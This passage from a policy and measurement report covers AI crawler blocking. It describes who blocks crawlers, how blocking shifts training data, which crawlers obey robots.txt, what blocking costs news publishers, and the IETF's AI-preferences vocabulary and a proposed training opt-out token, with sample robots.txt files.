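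A hosting company can also refuse to send a page, whatever robots.txt contains. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, offers this as an option. In October 2024, 5.7% of its customers among the top 10,000 sites had turned it on. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, but Lawenda, who cites the company, writes that it asks the owners of new domains whether to block them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that, more recently, one large network has begun to block AI agents by default on pages with advertisements, for new domains.

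None of this appears in robots.txt. When Liu and colleagues visited the top 10,000 sites under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, 14% blocked the visits, and only 2% of those sites also had rules against the two names in robots.txt. All the counts in the table therefore miss a good deal of blocking.

### Who blocks, and what is left to train on

Reputable outlets block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so blocking changes the mix of text available to AI developers as well as reducing the amount. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared their reputable outlets with several hundred sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as sources of misinformation. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites with a robots.txt file fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 60.0% of the reputable ones. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation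 sites named fewer than one. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the gap, since 10 of the 14 misinformation sites in the world's top 10,000 that the researchers could reach didn't fully block any AI crawler.

The gap in actual access may be smaller, though. When the researchers requested each site's home page under the name ClaudeBot, servers refused the request at 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. So a misinformation site whose robots.txt doesn't mention AI may still block ClaudeBot, perhaps because of a setting at its hosting company.

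Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern along political lines. Among their 3,668 rated outlets, 58.0% of the politically neutral ones blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. They also classified about 15,200 websites of all kinds by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with only about 7% of those with a strongly Democratic or strongly Republican audience. There was no such split in September 2022, before ChatGPT, when 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of partisan ones blocked Common Crawl.

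It is harder to show that any of this has changed the training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared releases of FineWeb, the larger English dataset from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn, for 2020 and 2025. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Both changes fit the blocking pattern. But the comparison starts three years before GPTBot existed, and the web changed a lot in that time, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti rightly make no causal claim.

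Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a decline in educational quality and found none. A model that scores text for educational quality rated 8.3% of FineWeb as educational before 2022 and 9.7% since. They leave the effect of the shift in sources on models trained on the data to later research.

### Which crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues built two small websites with ordinary text and pictures. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers with a wildcard, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages and recorded every visit from September 2024 to March 2025.

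Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once, which is odd because it is supposed to act only on a user's request, and it did not request robots.txt.

In November 2024 the researchers also asked AI assistants to open the two sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed robots.txt. Other companies run the add-on apps in ChatGPT's store, and among the 5,000 most popular of these the researchers identified 23 separate crawlers that could fetch web pages. Only one obeyed robots.txt. Of the others, 20 never requested the file, one usually skipped it, and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly.

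Large companies' training crawlers thus had a good record of obeying robots.txt, while the crawlers that fetch pages for a user had a poor one. Perplexity and Meta both state that their user-triggered crawlers may ignore robots.txt, so the rules against Perplexity-User that Buzzstream found on 18 of the 50 biggest news sites probably have little effect. The distinction has become more important because user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*.

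The researchers recognised crawlers by their declared names and IP addresses, so the test would have missed any crawler posing as an ordinary browser. The two test sites were also little known and had nothing that anyone would go to much trouble to get.

In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot on five websites that refused such crawlers and had unique, frequently updated information. Both crawlers retrieved the information anyway. On the researchers' own server, ChatGPT-User also fetched addresses that robots.txt disallowed. This conflicts with the triggered test by Liu and colleagues. The crawler may have changed between the two tests, or it may have used an old copy of robots.txt, which Liu and colleagues mention as a known problem. The conflict has mattered less since December 2025, because OpenAI no longer promises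 that ChatGPT-User will follow robots.txt.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether language models could reproduce text from sites that refuse AI crawlers. Closed models had memorised 382 of 2,622 sentences and open models 93. This is weak evidence that crawlers disobeyed the sites' rules, because developers could have obtained the text before the sites blocked them or through Common Crawl. In 5,880 cases, a site's rules for an AI company's own crawler conflicted with its rules for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

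Kim and colleagues (2025) instead studied the server logs of working websites. According to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' summary of the results, AI crawlers complied moderately well, and some apparent violations came from impostors using a known crawler's name. Kim and colleagues also found that crawlers obey strict rules less often than mild ones. This is a problem for publishers, because when a reputable news site names an AI crawler, it imposes the strictest rule, a full block, 98.4% of the time.

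### What blocking costs publishers

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers might lose readers if chatbots then mention it less. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tried to measure this for 30 large American newspaper publishers, 24 of which eventually blocked AI crawlers. They compared each publisher's traffic before and after its block with that of publishers that hadn't blocked yet or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking.

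Three sources of traffic data gave nearly the same estimate. One was a panel that records only human browsing, so the blocked crawlers don't account for all the missing visits. But the uncertainty is large, and only one of the three confidence intervals excludes zero. Over a longer period the estimates stay negative but lose statistical significance after about 20 weeks. The researchers found no drop among smaller publishers, ranked 101st to 500th.

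Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers that blocked AI crawlers appeared less often in chatbots' answers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This is hard to accept in full because the drop came within six weeks. Blocking GPTBot changes only what later models learn, so it could hardly have altered ChatGPT's answers that soon. Blocking ChatGPT-User could have, but chatbots sent publishers few readers at the time. Still, the timing of the drop doesn't look like a coincidence, because when Zhao and Berman assigned the publishers random blocking dates 50 times, no draw produced as large a fall. Their main estimates stop in May 2024, when Google introduced AI summaries in its search results, so the effect of blocking today could be quite different.

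## What the findings imply for a standard vocabulary

The studies found that many sites' lists of AI crawlers are incomplete or out of date. The IETF's AI Preferences working group (aipref) is drafting a vocabulary that would let a site name the uses it objects to instead of listing crawlers. The work is well behind schedule. On 30 October 2026, four large AI companies backed a simpler mechanism that the group had not yet considered.

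### From a workshop to draft 08

The Internet Architecture Board, a sister body of the IETF, held a workshop on AI opt-outs on 19 and 20 September 2024. "Consent in Crisis" was among the papers. Nottingham and Krishnan (2025), in *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*, write that the workshop's purpose was to explore "practical opt-out mechanisms for AI". The version from the RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's finished documents, describes the burden on publishers, who have to find out how each company's opt-out works, then keep watching for new companies and changed policies. According to the report, a more significant problem is that a crawler receives a site's preference when it fetches a page, but a model may use the page much later.

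The IETF approved the working group's charter on 7 January 2025, with Nottingham and Krishnan as chairs. The group was to deliver a vocabulary and a way of attaching preferences to web content, both by August 2025. In September 2025 the deadline moved to August 2026, according to the group history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, but the group missed that date too.

Open Future, the policy organisation that had responded to the audit, proposed a vocabulary in March 2025, and the group adopted it as its working draft in May. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) describes how participants then disagreed about the vocabulary's scope, its legal basis and what preference signals were meant to do.

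The proposed categories changed during the debate. The IETF circulated draft 02 with five: automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use and search. Draft 03 dropped AI use. Draft 08, from September 2026, has only AI training, AI use and search, and it opens with a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS".

Search is one reason agreement is hard. The IETF explained in an October 2025 update that search engines use AI at many stages, however the results look to users. A site that refused "AI" as a technology might therefore also refuse ordinary search. The update recommends that sites state preferences about the purpose of the processing, which leaves developers free to choose their tools.

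### The three usage categories

Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the full title of draft 08, define the categories as follows:

- AI Training means using a page to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. It doesn't include training a model that is used only for other tasks, such as classification, even if that model could generate text.
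- AI Use means giving a page to a generative model as input when the user did not provide the page directly. A chatbot does this when it looks up an article to answer a question.
- Search means using a page in an application whose main purpose is to select pages and send people to them. The results have to link to the original, and any excerpts have to help users judge whether a result is relevant. Generating summaries doesn't count as search.

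A site can allow or disallow each use. If it does neither, its preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should assume. When two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies unless the conflict can be resolved another way. For example, if a newspaper's robots.txt allows AI training but the page itself arrives with a refusal, the refusal applies. A licensing contract would normally override both.

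Search overrides the other two categories. A newspaper that allows search and disallows AI training would still let a search engine train models on its articles, provided the engine used those models only for search as defined above. An AI-written summary at the top of the results page would fall outside Search and, on the most natural reading, under AI Use. The newspaper could therefore refuse the summary but keep its link in the results. It can't do this by naming crawlers if the same crawler serves both.

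### A shared name for AI training

Kevin Kelley, who works at Anthropic, submitted the draft *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* on 30 October 2026. It proposes that a site would write an ordinary robots.txt group, but put `__usage_ai-training` on the user-agent line where a crawler's name would normally go. Kelley calls this a policy token, which is unrelated to the tokens used to count training text. Allow and Disallow lines then state which paths may be used for AI Training, as defined in the working group's vocabulary.

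The policy token's group does not restrict fetching, so a crawler that respects it may still request every page. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that the wildcard never matches the policy token, so existing robots.txt files express no preference through it.

The working group already had its own method, a new robots.txt line called Content-Usage. But Sasson says Google's parser discards lines it doesn't recognise, whereas a policy token looks like any other user-agent name. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, sees this compatibility as the proposal's main advantage, because many crawlers already in use could read the token sooner.

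Kelley's draft is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, which receives over 1,000 such drafts a year. The working group may adopt it, merge it into its own draft or do neither. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, argues that the draft's status may not matter much. If sites use the token and the largest companies read it, it could become the standard in practice.

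The companies' promises differ in timing and scope. Rijo (2026) compared their start dates in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. In the table, "grounding" means giving a model web pages to draw on as it answers.

| Company | Start | What a refusal through the policy token will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
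| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of foundational generative models |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date | No separate details announced |

*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's plan to treat the refusal as a block on Google-Extended, unless the site has a rule for Google-Extended itself. This gives the refusal a wider scope at Google, because Google-Extended covers grounding as well as training. Sasson found no documented way to refuse only training. A site could stay in Gemini's answers by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that would allow training too. At Google, a token defined as a refusal of AI Training will therefore also block part of what draft 08 calls AI Use.

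Google Search Console has a separate opt-out for the AI features in Google Search, and Google states that this opt-out doesn't affect training. A publisher that objects to both training and AI summaries in search will need two settings.

Microsoft separates training from grounding. Sites can set a grounding preference for each page, and the default allows grounding. A middle setting lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use a page but keeps it out of the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs. Sasson warns that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page. A publisher that converts its pages gradually would therefore lose protection on the pages it hasn't yet converted.

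OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing crawler controls will continue to apply, but doesn't explain what will happen if a site refuses training through the policy token while allowing GPTBot.

### A publisher that wants search but no training

Suppose that a small magazine wants to appear in search results but doesn't want AI companies to train on its articles. Today it has to list the crawlers and control names it knows:

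```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

In the aipref format, it would state the two preferences directly:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

This follows the sample in Illyes and Thomson's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) and uses the labels from draft 08. The magazine has left out `ai-use`, so its preference about chatbots' answers is unknown. It could put a path before the preferences to cover only part of the site, under the grammar in the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (October 2025). The syntax may still change. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* described the attachment draft as lapsed in August 2026, although Cooper still counted it among the group's adopted drafts in November.

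With the policy token, the file would be:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

This version expresses no preference about search. Search engines may simply fetch the pages, as they always could.

Now a new company sends a crawler called NewBot. Under the first file, NewBot matches the wildcard, so it may fetch everything, and it finds no objection to training. To refuse, the magazine has to discover NewBot and add its name to the file, and by then the company may already have the articles. The other two files also let NewBot fetch everything, but they already refuse training when it first visits. This helps only if the company supports the format and chooses to respect the refusal.

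The aipref version has a weakness that the policy token avoids. If the magazine later wrote a separate group for NewBot, perhaps to keep it out of an archive, the wildcard group would no longer apply to NewBot, and the magazine would have to repeat the Content-Usage line there. According to Rijo, one of Kelley's stated goals is that sites shouldn't have to restate existing rules.

None of the four companies honours the policy token yet, so the magazine would also need to keep its list of names.

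### How well the design fits the findings

Longpre and colleagues proposed standard names for crawling purposes after finding gaps and errors in sites' lists of crawlers, and the workshop report describes the burden of keeping such lists. A shared name for training could also reduce the side effects of blocking Common Crawl, though this is an inference. If a site refused only training, Common Crawl could keep its pages for linguists and historians, but developers using the archive would have to check which preference applied.

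Longpre and colleagues also proposed a search-only permission, and their data support a Search category because few sites that blocked other organisations also blocked Google Search. Shoptet's template is further evidence for the category, although it reflects the platform's choice more than the shops'. Neither source tested the boundary in draft 08, which separates links and excerpts from summaries.

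The evidence for AI Use is weaker. Sites block retrieval crawlers less often than training crawlers, which suggests that some owners would set different preferences for the two uses. No measurement study connects this difference to the draft, and part of it may exist because some owners have heard of GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. The category's scope is also unsettled, because Keller and Thomson leave open whether a user who gives a chatbot a link has provided the page "directly". If so, much user-triggered fetching would fall outside AI Use, including some of the visits that sites now try to stop by blocking ChatGPT-User.

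The platform defaults that Lawenda found raise another problem. Keller and Thomson warn that robots.txt shows only that a preference came from the server, so a reader can't tell whether the owner or the platform chose it. The rule that the most restrictive statement wins could make this worse, because a platform template that disallowed training would normally override a shop owner who allowed it by another method. This too is an inference, but it follows directly from the rule.

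Some of the restrictions that the audit found in terms of service have no counterpart in the vocabulary. For example, Draft 08 has no category for non-commercial use, and it doesn't let a site allow training on condition that the model credits its sources. The closest provision to a credit condition is the requirement that search results link to the original.

The specification doesn't cover disobedience. Keller and Thomson write that a company receiving a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it, so a new vocabulary would not have made Bytespider obey. The vocabulary could still matter legally because, as Cooper notes, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting machine-readable preferences. But researchers couldn't tell from server logs alone whether companies were following those preferences.

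### A small vocabulary or a finer one

Training is the category closest to agreement. Cooper reports that the group has made progress on its definition and has mostly settled Search after more heated discussion, while AI Use and related terms remain contentious. If the group waited for agreement on the whole vocabulary, sites would have to keep listing crawlers by name. Few site owners use even the simple controls they have, so a long list of categories might go largely unused.

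Broad categories also risk restricting uses that have little to do with commercial AI. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble (2026) defends automated access because it supports tools for finding, preserving and analysing information. The automated processing category in the early drafts could have let sites refuse many such tools at once.

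Cooper objects that the policy token has no equivalent for search, even though Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the entire web search market, both support it. They could have made "search: yes; AI training: no" easy to declare. Cooper also points out that the industry's attention has shifted from training to how models use pages when they answer questions.

The second point seems more serious. The magazine in the example loses little by not declaring that it welcomes search, because search engines will fetch its pages anyway. But if it wants links without AI summaries, it can't express that with the policy token and has to use a different control at each company. Blocking rates for retrieval crawlers suggest that this matters to news publishers in particular.

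More categories could be added later, because draft 08 requires software to ignore labels it doesn't know. Adding conditions to a permission is riskier. If a future extension let a site write `train-ai=y;noncommercial`, meaning that only non-commercial developers may train, software built for draft 08 would ignore the condition and treat the line as unconditional permission. It would be safer to start with a refusal and add an exception, such as `train-ai=n;except=research`. Older software would ignore the exception, so a university might miss text it was allowed to use, but no company would read the line as permission the site hadn't given.
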